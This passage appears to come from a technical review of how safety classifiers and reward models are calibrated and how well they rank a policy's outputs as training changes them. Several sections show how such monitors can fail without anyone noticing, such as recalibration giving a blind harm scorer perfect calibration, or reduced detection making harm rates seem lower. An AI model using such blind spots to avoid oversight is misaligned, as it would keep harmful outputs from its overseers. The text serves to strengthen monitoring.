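Here σ is the logistic function and logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) is its inverse. Changing b moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. The tester picks the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fitted both parameters for its reward on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then froze them while the policy trained. The method suits small data sets because it has only two parameters to estimate, which is why *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses it for sepsis and delirium.

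Isotonic regression assumes only that the harm rate does not fall as the score rises. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, lists the outputs in order of score and starts with each label, 0 or 1, as its own estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives both the average of their labels, repeating this until the estimates never fall. For example, labels of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become estimates of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The merged blocks act as bins determined by the data, which removes the arbitrary choice of bins in ECE. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that this map gives the best fit of any non-decreasing map under a very broad class of loss functions.

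Neither method can correct a wrong order, because a strictly increasing map preserves the order and a non-decreasing map can at best turn it into a tie. Both of Scorer B's groups have a harm rate of 20%, so the best Platt fit has a = 0, and isotonic regression merges everything into one block. Either way, every output gets 0.20. The resulting scorer, Scorer C, has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is still 0.50. Recalibration has removed the calibration error, which alone could have revealed the fault to a tester using bins.

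A reversed ranking is a partial exception. Suppose all 20 harmful outputs were among those scored 0.05. An unrestricted Platt fit would then have a negative a, which would reverse the ranking and make it useful again. Isotonic regression would still assign 0.20 to every output. Unless the ranking is reversed like this, restoring the order requires information that the score does not contain.

Recalibration can also damage a good ranking. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method that Gupta and Ramdas recommended in 2022 because it had the lowest calibration error in their tests on image classifiers. They had not reported accuracy or any measure of overall performance. The method, a form of histogram binning, gives all images in a bin the same probability for a class. Resin applied it to seven classifiers on a data set with 100 kinds of object. Average miscalibration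 fell to less than a tenth of its former level, but the measure of discrimination fell by more than 80%, and accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoothed version of isotonic regression, which interpolates between blocks and so creates fewer ties, reduced miscalibration by less but kept accuracy at 77.3%.

This could also happen to a safety classifier when harm is rare. If one output in 100 is harmful and each bin holds a tenth of the outputs, no bin can have a harm rate above 10%. Binning would then remove every high score, however well the raw scores separated harmful outputs from harmless ones.

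### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the label, where 1 stands for harmful and 0 for harmless. Lower is better. It is strictly proper, which means that a scorer gets the lowest expected value only by giving the true probabilities. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

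Suppose a scorer uses only a few distinct scores, s_k is one of them, o_k is the harm rate among the outputs that receive it, and π is the overall harm rate. Then

miscalibration = Σ (n_k / n)(s_k − o_k)²

discrimination = Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − π)²

uncertainty = π(1 − π)

Miscalibration is like ECE, but it uses the squared gaps between scores and harm rates instead of the absolute gaps. Discrimination measures how much harm rates differ between groups with different scores. Uncertainty depends only on the overall harm rate, so no scorer can change it.

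| Scorer | Mean score | ECE | AUROC | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the policy update | 0.20 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| B, after the update | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| C, after recalibration | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Scorer A's discrimination and Scorer B's miscalibration are both 0.09 because the two scorers depart from the base rate by the same amounts, up to 0.80 for some outputs and down to 0.05 for others. Those departures matched real differences in harm before the update but were entirely error afterwards. Recalibration removed the error by removing the departures, but it could not restore the discrimination.

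*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that miscalibration can itself be split into the part that adding a constant to every score would remove and the part that would remain. For the Brier score, the removable part is the squared difference between the mean score and the harm rate. Scorer B's removable part is 0 and its remaining part is 0.09, so comparing its mean score with the harm rate cannot detect any of its miscalibration.

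Murphy's formulas are exact only when the scores take a limited set of values. For scores that are nearly all different, Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration by how much isotonic regression lowers the Brier score, and discrimination by how much the recalibrated scores improve on a constant forecast. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) applies this method to probabilities derived from language models, and warns that it can be optimistic on small samples because the isotonic fit uses the test labels.

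A proper score doesn't need to be split when choosing between scorers on the same outputs, because it already covers both ranking and calibration, as Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. A constant forecast of the base rate has an ECE of 0, so *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports ECE but never uses it to decide between methods. It relies on the Brier score and log-loss, two proper scores that don't have this flaw. In the example, the Brier score puts A first, C second and B last.

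The Brier score is less helpful for diagnosing problems. In the town where it rains one day in five, the forecaster who always says 20% scores 0 − 0 + 0.16, and the one who says 60% before wet days and 40% before dry days scores 0.16 − 0.16 + 0.16. Their totals are the same, but recalibration helps only the second forecaster. A developer who recalibrates Scorer B will see its Brier score improve from 0.25 to 0.16 and may wrongly conclude that the classifier has recovered.

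Brier scores are also hard to compare when the harm rate changes. If the policy becomes safer and only 2% of its outputs are harmful, uncertainty falls from 0.16 to about 0.02. A classifier that gives every output 0.02 then has a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than Scorer A's 0.07, even though it has no ranking ability. For this reason, *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* compares the parts only within one data set. Alternatively, a tester can report the average squared error separately for harmful and harmless outputs. These errors are 0.21 and 0.03 for Scorer A, and 0.73 and 0.13 for Scorer B. Prati and Johari prove that, among Brier-type measures, only those that depend solely on these two errors are unaffected by the harm rate.

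### How far calibration and ranking can separate

Mean calibration puts no limit on how badly a scorer ranks. Full calibration does, because it fixes the AUROC once the scores are known.

Draw two outputs at random, with scores S and S′. If the scorer is fully calibrated, the first is harmful with probability S and the second is harmless with probability 1 − S′. The probability that the first is harmful, the second is harmless and the first has the higher score is therefore the average of S(1 − S′) over all draws, counting draws with S ≤ S′ as zero. AUROC considers only pairs of a harmful and a harmless output, so the last step is to divide by the probability of drawing such a pair, which is π(1 − π):

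expected AUROC = E[S(1 − S′)1{S > S′}] / (π(1 − π)) + half the ties

The symbol 1{S > S′} equals 1 if S is greater than S′ and 0 otherwise. The ties term is ½E[S(1 − S′)1{S = S′}], divided by the same π(1 − π). The calculation needs no labels, because a calibrated scorer's average score equals π. For Scorer A, the correctly ordered pairs contribute 0.1216 and half the ties contribute 0.0184. Their sum is 0.14, and 0.14 / 0.16 = 0.875, which matches Scorer A's actual AUROC. Scorer B has the same scores and therefore the same expected AUROC, but its actual AUROC is 0.50.

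A little algebra gives a form that is easier to interpret:

expected AUROC = ½ + E|S − S′| / (4π(1 − π))

At a fixed harm rate, the AUROC of a fully calibrated scorer depends only on the average gap between the scores of two random outputs. So if its ranking gets worse, either its scores have moved closer together, as in Scorer C, or it is no longer fully calibrated, as in Scorer B. In both cases, the mean score can still match the harm rate.

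Most real losses of ranking ability would be partial. Suppose that after the update, ten of the 20 outputs scored 0.80 are harmful, along with ten of the 80 scored 0.05. The mean score still equals the fraction of outputs that are harmful, but ECE is 0.12 and AUROC is 0.69. Recalibration changes the two scores to 0.50 and 0.125, which returns ECE to 0. AUROC remains 0.69, and the gap between the scores halves from 0.75 to 0.375.

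Sadatsafavi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole ROC curves. In their illustration, a risk model has an AUROC of 0.740 in the population it was developed for. The AUROC is 0.641 both in a population whose patients are more alike and in one where the predictor is more weakly linked to the disease. Among the more similar patients, the model is still calibrated and the expected curve falls with the real one, but where the link is weaker, the expected curve stays where it was while the real one falls. Comparing the two curves therefore distinguishes two causes of a lower AUROC that the AUROC alone cannot.

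They also prove a converse: if a model has mean calibration and its real and expected ROC curves match at every point, it is fully calibrated. Neither condition is enough alone. In simulations, they distorted the predicted risks without changing the average or the order of patients. A test of the average detected miscalibration about 5% of the time, the same rate as for a perfectly calibrated model. When they instead multiplied all the predicted odds by a constant, the curves stayed close together and only the test of the average detected the miscalibration.

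A Bradley–Terry reward model has a similar limit. If it is calibrated for pairs, the higher-scoring answer wins with the probability that the formula gives, so

expected pairwise accuracy = average of σ(|r(a) − r(b)|)

Suppose a reward model scores three pairs of responses, with reward gaps of 0, 1 and 2. These gaps correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88% that the higher-scoring response is the better one, so the model's expected accuracy is 70%. If a policy update shrinks every gap to a quarter of its size, the expected accuracy falls to 56%, and an actual accuracy of 56% is consistent with good calibration. If accuracy falls to 56% while the gaps stay the same, the reward model has become overconfident.

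These limits apply to the set of outputs on which the tester measures calibration, so if that set pools prompts, ranking within each prompt can still be lost. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to half of each prompt's outputs and 0.1 to the other half, and both scores are calibrated for every prompt. If an update makes it score like the earlier classifier that looked only at the prompt, the pooled scores, ECE and AUROC stay the same, but AUROC within each prompt falls from 0.90 to 0.50. To rule this out, a tester also has to check the spread of scores within prompts.

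### A working check of the average

Checking the average is still worthwhile, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) turns it into a practical procedure for comparing whole policies without paying a strong judge to grade every answer. A cheap judge gives each answer a score S. A strong judge, about 16 times as expensive, gives a small sample of answers a reference grade Y between 0 and 1. The procedure then fits a function f(S, X) that predicts Y from S and other features X, such as the answer's length. The final step of the fit is an isotonic regression, which keeps the average prediction equal to the average grade in the sample. The average of f over a policy's answers estimates how good that policy is.

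The function f comes from one policy's answers and may not suit another's. So for each new policy they collect some reference grades, recommending about 50 to 200, and test whether

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

This is mean calibration on the new policy's outputs. If the test fails, the developer should refit f or decline to report an absolute quality level for that policy.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this with five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They fitted f on answers from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a model set up to give poor, confusing answers. The first three passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average difference of −0.31, which means the recalibrated cheap judge overrated its answers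 by almost a third of the scale. In a separate test on programming tasks, a model that judged its own answers also failed, with a difference of −0.065.

Scorers B and C would both pass. With harm labels as Y and their scores as f, the average difference is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 in each case, and a larger sample would only confirm it. Landesberg and Narayan write that the test does not rule out miscalibration in subgroups or at extreme scores, and they suggest checking the differences separately in each tenth of the score distribution to catch errors that cancel. That check would expose Scorer B, whose differences are −0.60 in the high group and +0.15 in the low one. Scorer C would still pass, because it gives every item the same score, 0.20, which equals the overall harm rate.

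The framework is meant to rank policies, which depends on averages, so this is not a flaw. With reference grades for 5% of answers, it ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of using the strong judge throughout. This "pairwise accuracy" is for pairs of policies, so it doesn't measure how often the judge can pick the better of two answers to one prompt, which is what best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning need.

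Adding answer length as an input to f raised the accuracy for policies from 91.8% to 94.4%, averaged over all the sample sizes and labelling budgets tested. A map that uses more than the score can change the order of answers, so it can correct a judge's bias toward long ones, which recalibrating the score alone cannot do.

### The opposite failure in medicine

Calibration can also fail while ranking stays the same, and a change in the harm rate is enough to cause this. Scorer A gives 0.80 to 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. If those shares stay the same but only 200 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, Scorer A gives 0.80 to 160 harmful and 490 harmless outputs, so only about 25% of the outputs scored 0.80 are harmful. The average score is about 0.10, five times the true harm rate, but AUROC is still 0.875.

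Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict the injury, using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ranking ability, with AUROCs of about 0.75 according to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. But all seven increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Calibration drifted most in the regression models, while the errors of the random forest and the neural network stayed small.

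The review's other example is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Over a decade in Britain and Ireland, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. The review concludes that calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination when a model is used in a new place or at a different time.

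Reward models can also lose calibration while keeping most of their ranking ability. When Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of successful to failed attempts in their training data from 2:1 to 1:8, ECE on one policy's attempts rose from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUROC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. In such cases, recalibration on fresh labels can fix most of the miscalibration, because the scores still rank outputs nearly as well as before.

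## What each use of a score requires

Few uses of a score need every kind of ranking and calibration. To find out what a particular use needs, a developer can alter the scores, for example by doubling them, and check whether the result changes. If it stays the same, the use doesn't depend on any property the alteration removed.

### Choosing one answer

Best-of-n sampling needs a good answer to score highest. The order of the other answers and how far ahead the top score is don't matter, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the choice unchanged. The function can differ between prompts, because best-of-n never compares answers to different prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for this use.

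Some systems accept or reject each answer instead of comparing scores. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a selector that submits a random answer from those that a verifier (a scorer that judges correctness) has accepted. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 18% of all answers are correct and accepted, and 8% are wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is correct 69% of the time. With five samples, the selector succeeds in 54% of cases, and more samples cannot raise that above 69%. This limit depends on the verifier's acceptance threshold. Transforming the scores so that some cross the threshold changes the result, even if their order stays the same.

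### Training on several answers

GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, so multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant has no effect, even if the multiplier and constant differ between prompts. Functions that change the relative gaps between rewards do affect training. In the earlier example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 became −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. If the developer first passes the rewards through the logistic function, which preserves their order, the results are −1.58, −0.10, +0.61 and +1.06. Training now makes the third answer, which was neutral before, more probable. Pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases.

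*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that does not divide by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward in a group still has no effect, but doubling the rewards doubles the update. In both versions, a group whose answers all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the update. The classifier that looked only at the prompt had a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and was fully calibrated, but it would be useless as a reward because it gives every answer to a prompt the same score.

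If rewards are simply 0 or 1, the requirement becomes very precise. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a verifier that accepts correct answers at one rate (TPR) and wrong answers at another (FPR). The average GRPO advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is J/σ, where J = TPR − FPR and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly and η is the learning rate, then

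dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

p falls towards 0 when J is positive, rises towards 1 when J is negative, and does not move systematically when J = 0. As long as J stays positive, a noisier verifier only slows the fall. A score with only two values has an AUROC of ½ + J/2, so training changes direction exactly where AUROC within the prompt crosses 0.5. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

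The equation gives every wrong answer to a prompt the same chance of acceptance. Real verifiers may accept one kind of wrong answer much more often than others, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Training would then make that kind of answer more common, which would raise the FPR and could shrink J even if the verifier never changed.

Some methods depend on the size of rewards more directly. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, start with a few candidate answers and calculate a target probability for each one:

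q_i ∝ p_i × exp(η r_i / τ)

Here p_i is the answer's current probability among the candidates, r_i is its reward, η is a step size and τ a temperature. The policy then trains to match the targets. Suppose two answers are equally probable, their rewards differ by one point, and η/τ is 1. Their targets are 73% and 27%. If the reward model exaggerates the gap threefold, the targets become 95% and 5%. Adding a constant to both rewards leaves the targets unchanged, but multiplying both by a constant changes them.

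Zhang and colleagues therefore think their method is more sensitive to calibration than methods that use only the order of a pair. They have not yet tested this. In a small trial, their method ordered 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for a method that learns from preference pairs without a reward model, but the trial did not vary calibration. Ordinary RLHF can have the same sensitivity because it often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With that penalty, the ideal policy has the same form as the formula above, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty.

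### Blocking, reviewing and counting

A fixed threshold requires scores that separate the classes well and stay on a stable scale. If a policy update lowers every logit by 1, an output's score can fall from 0.60 to 0.36, and a filter that blocks scores above 0.50 would now let it through. AUROC stays the same, and lowering the threshold by 1 logit would restore the old decisions. If the threshold isn't adjusted, a change to the scores is harmless only when it moves none of them across the threshold.

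A developer can also calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If passing a harmful output is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the classifier should block an output when its probability of harm, s, satisfies 9s > 1 − s, or s > 0.10. This requires the scores to be calibrated around 0.10. The classifier should block outputs scored 0.80 whether they are harmful 80% or 95% of the time.

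A review queue of fixed length requires scores that put outputs in the right order, but their scale does not matter. If reviewers read the day's 300 highest-scoring outputs, applying the same strictly increasing function to every score leaves them with the same 300. When two versions of a policy share a queue, the classifier may give systematically lower scores to the new version's outputs. Reviewers will then mostly see the old version's outputs, even though the classifier ranks outputs within each version as well as before.

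A developer who reports a harm rate by averaging scores needs only mean calibration, because shuffling the scores among the outputs would not change the estimate. Comparing two policy versions requires mean calibration on each version separately.

Developers who count flagged outputs instead have to correct for the classifier's errors:

harm rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. It flags 6.7% of outputs in total, and correcting for these error rates gives the true harm rate of 2%. Then a policy update changes the style of the harmful outputs but not their share, and the classifier catches only 60% of them. It now flags 6.1% of outputs. A developer who still uses the old error rates will report a harm rate of 1.3%, so the classifier's loss of ranking ability will look like an improvement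 in safety.

| Use | What the scores must get right | Changes that leave the result the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The top answer to each prompt | Any strictly increasing function, which can differ between prompts |
| GRPO | Order and relative gaps within each prompt | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, both of which can differ between prompts |
| Dr. GRPO, or matching a target distribution | Order and absolute gaps within each prompt | Adding a constant, which can differ between prompts |
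| Fixed threshold | Separation at the threshold, on a stable scale | Functions that move no score across the threshold |
| Review queue of fixed length | Which outputs across all prompts belong at the top | Any strictly increasing function, the same for all outputs |
| Harm rate from average scores | The mean | Anything that preserves the mean, including shuffling |

### The two SWE-RM verifiers

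Shum and colleagues' tests of two verifiers on software agents support the distinction between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Both verifiers improved best-of-n results by almost the same amount, but reinforcement learning worked with Verifier A and collapsed with Verifier B, which had a lower AUROC and a higher ECE.

Verifier B was worse than Verifier A at both ranking and calibration, but it also had different training data, so the experiment does not show what caused the collapse. Both verifiers learned from 20,000 attempts at programming tasks. A's attempts came from several policies and several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one outside policy and one collection, with four failures for every success. The AUROC also pools 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so part of A's advantage may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which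 does not help an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task.

Shum and colleagues later trained one agent on the scores of their best reward model and another on the scores of a reward model they call poorly calibrated. The first agent solved 20.4% of tasks on one benchmark and 31.3% on another, while the second solved 12.0% and 15.0%. The poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUROC and had been trained on only 5,000 attempts, so we can't tell from this comparison, as with the previous one, how much of the gap came from calibration.

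Full calibration does not guarantee that a reward model gives the same average policy update as the true labels would. Shum and colleagues argue that it does, as a theoretical reason why calibration should matter. But a reward model that gives every attempt the overall success rate is fully calibrated, and its average update is zero. The two updates match if the score is the probability of success for each individual attempt, which is much closer to strong calibration.

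In a comparison of five training-data mixtures, with ratios of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8, calibration varied much more than ranking ability. On attempts by the larger of two policies, ECE ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, while AUROC stayed between 0.734 and 0.755. Best-of-32 success stayed between 69.4% and 71.8%, and the highest rate came from a model with an ECE of 0.299. This is expected if best-of-n does not depend on calibration.

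The mixture should affect calibration more than ranking. Going from 2:1 to 1:8 divides the odds of success in the training data by 16. An ideal model would divide all its predicted odds by 16 too, so a score of 0.80 would become 0.20, but the order of the scores would not change. The real models did not fit this pattern exactly, since ECE was lower at 1:4 than at 1:2. Still, training policies with two of these models would have tested calibration with ranking held nearly constant. The published reinforcement learning runs do not include that comparison.

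### Does ranking accuracy predict training results?

Several studies have found a weak relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, although higher accuracy should produce better policies if reinforcement learning needs good ranking within prompts.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against it under controlled conditions. Its ten reward models started from the same language model and trained on the same comparisons, but each had a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite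 different policies.

The same study compared several measures on five responses per prompt. The ranking-based measures had correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 with the results, while ECE, calculated from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, had correlations of only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is evidence that ranking matters more than calibration in these two uses. But PPO ran without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and such a penalty would have made the scale of the rewards more important.

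Correlations are lower in less controlled settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the models' performance in best-of-n and PPO, and found Spearman correlations between 0.03 and 0.37. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between accuracy and training results was between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks. On one of them, though, every reward model had accuracy between 73% and 76%, and such small differences are unlikely to predict much.

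Razin and colleagues show that a policy can learn slowly even from a reward model that orders every pair of outputs correctly. This happens when the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs that the policy is likely to write. They measure the spread by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random outputs to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −⅓, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold.

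One experiment tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters separately on each of six reward models. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and its scores were treated as the true rewards. Five of the reward models had been trained on different mixtures of stored responses and the policy's own outputs. The sixth was the true reward with the gaps between scores compressed, so its accuracy was 100% but its variance was low. The policy improved more slowly with this sixth model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the imperfect rewards stopped helping sooner than the true reward and could make the policy worse.

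After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model. Among the other five, the models with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's outputs. Unlike GRPO, the algorithm in this experiment did not divide rewards by the standard deviation of each group. That division would undo a uniform compression of the rewards, so low variance might be less of a handicap under GRPO.

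The results also show that accuracy on stored responses can be misleading. The reward model trained only on the policy's outputs ordered 66% of on-policy pairs and 63% of stored pairs correctly. The one trained only on stored responses ordered 59% of on-policy pairs and 76% of stored pairs correctly. A developer who tested only on stored pairs would have chosen the second model, even though it worked poorly for training the policy.

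### Misrankings that do no damage

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the correlations are also weak because some ranking errors have no effect on training and some help. In their simplified model, training raises an output's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. An output with a below-average reward generally doesn't become more probable, so it makes little difference whether its reward is slightly or far too low. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect.

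An error in the reward model can help training when a mediocre output is much more probable than the best one. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is −0.44. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre output's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time and can remain stuck for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, only the best output has a positive advantage, and the policy shifts directly towards it.

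Harm-aware accuracy is a version of pairwise accuracy that ignores some of the harmless errors. Let y⁺ be the preferred output, y⁻ the worse one, and V the average reward that the reward model gives to the current policy's outputs for the same prompt. A pair counts as correct if

r(y⁻) < max{r(y⁺), V}

If V is 5 and the reward model gives the preferred output 2 and the worse one 3, the pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the worse output scores 6 instead, the pair counts as an error under both. Harm-aware accuracy is a little too lenient when the preferred output is the best one available, because training will then push the policy away from it. Harm-aware accuracy also depends on the policy. As V rises during training, fewer misordered pairs count as errors, so harm-aware accuracy can improve even if the reward model orders every pair as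 before.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and treated a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations for both stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set.

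### Accuracy as an alarm within one pipeline

These correlations are relevant to choosing a reward model. A developer who already has one wants to know whether it still works on the current policy's outputs, and a measure that is a weak guide for choosing a model may be useful for this check. The 13 reward models differed in their training data, score gaps and typical mistakes, all of which can affect training. Within one pipeline, the reward model's parameters stay fixed, although its score gaps and mistakes can still change with the outputs.

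An alarm for severe failures also has a firmer basis than a ranking of good reward models, because the likely range of accuracy is different. It is hard to say whether a reward model with 76% accuracy will train a better policy than one with 73%. But if accuracy on the policy's own outputs falls to 50%, with errors spread evenly, best-of-n is no better than picking at random. With right-or-wrong rewards, the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic improvement when AUROC within a prompt falls to 0.5. The higher correlations in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, where the reward models differed only in label noise, also support using accuracy as an alarm, though that study still compared different reward models.

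None of these studies tests whether the alarm works, meaning whether ranking accuracy falls before the policy's true quality stalls or declines. A test would require many training runs with a fixed reward model. During each run, researchers would regularly sample several outputs per prompt from the current policy, get reference labels that do not depend on the reward model, and record both ranking accuracy and the policy's true quality. Some runs would have to be successful, because accuracy can also fall when the policy improves and its answers become harder to tell apart. The alarm would be of little use if it sounded in most successful runs or gave no earlier warning than reward variance, which developers can monitor without labels.

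## Why ranking weakens as the policy's outputs change

A scorer with fixed parameters can rank outputs less well after a policy update. The outputs may have become more alike, or training may have concentrated them in a range where the scorer was always unreliable. The outputs may also be unlike anything in the scorer's training data. If the scorer takes the policy's internal state as input instead of its text, the update can change what that input means. These causes often occur together, but they show up differently in the data.

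### Outputs become more alike

Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Quality is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ among answers to the same prompt. The correlation ρ between score and quality, and the pairwise accuracy that follows from it, are

ρ = σ / √(σ² + 1)

pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

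If σ is 1, the correlation is 0.71 and the accuracy is 75%. If a policy update halves the spread of quality to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the accuracy to about 65%. At a spread of 0.25, the accuracy is 58%. Accuracy falls because the differences in quality shrink while the scorer's errors stay the same size.

The average score does not show the drop in ranking accuracy. The noise averages out to zero, so the mean score equals the mean quality both before and after the update, even if training has made every answer better. The average quality lost to ranking errors also changes less than the accuracy does. Compared with always picking the better of two answers, picking the higher-scoring one loses an average of 0.17 points of quality before the update and 0.16 after it, because wrong choices become more common but each one loses less quality.

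Some evidence suggests that training makes outputs more alike. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a policy's responses, a measure of their variety, fell continuously during RLHF. But lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean that quality varies less, because a policy with only a few ways of answering a maths problem could still be right half the time. Selecting the best outputs does narrow the spread of quality. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the quality of the best of 16 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.54, so a policy that learned to imitate perfect best-of-16 sampling would have roughly half the original spread. By contrast, RLHF with a penalty for leaving the starting policy would ideally multiply each output's probability by an exponential function of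 its quality, which moves a normal distribution upwards without narrowing it. Since training may or may not narrow the spread, developers have to measure it.

Medical statisticians call this problem the case-mix effect, in which a risk model separates patients less well when the patients resemble each other. Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues developed a measure of its influence, the model-based concordance, in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the expected AUROC from the section on calibration. According to *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, the change in this measure between two groups of patients is the change in discrimination due to case mix.

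Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated the effect with a single predictor of disease. When they reduced the predictor's standard deviation from 1 to 0.75 and left its link to the disease unchanged, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The expected AUROC fell too, as in a similar illustration by Sadatsafavi and colleagues. In another simulation, they made the patients more varied and the link weaker. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, although a correct model would have reached 0.96. A stable AUROC can therefore hide a fault, for example if developers add more varied prompts to their test when they update the policy.

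How narrowing shows up in the data depends on what has narrowed. In the medical simulation, patients differ less in the variable that the model uses, so the predicted risks move closer together and remain calibrated. In the reward model example, only the quality narrows. The noise does not change, and the standard deviation of the scores falls only from 1.41 to 1.12. A two-point lead used to mean an 84% chance of being the better answer and now means 74%. If a developer fitted the map from score gaps to probabilities before the update, the expected pairwise accuracy afterwards is 71%, while the actual accuracy is 65%. Expected accuracy thus falls less than half as much as actual accuracy, even though the scorer has not changed. A gap between the two shows that the old probabilities no longer apply, but it doesn't prove that the scorer has become less precise.

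### Errors among the best outputs

As Shang and colleagues argued, misrankings among poor outputs do little harm in training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a complementary result about errors among the best outputs. In the paper's model, an output with true reward r* receives the score r = f(r*), and training weights each output's old probability by exp(r/β). This is the ideal result of RLHF when the penalty for leaving the starting policy has strength β, so a smaller β means more optimisation.

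Their Theorem 1 assumes that, for every prompt, the true rewards of the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the scores are spread in the same way. The scorer may give a score to the wrong output, but the overall distribution of scores is correct. Under these assumptions, misordering has no effect on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. The divergence depends only on how common each score is, and exchanging scores between outputs doesn't alter that. But the exchange does alter the trained policy's average true reward:

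E[r*] = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

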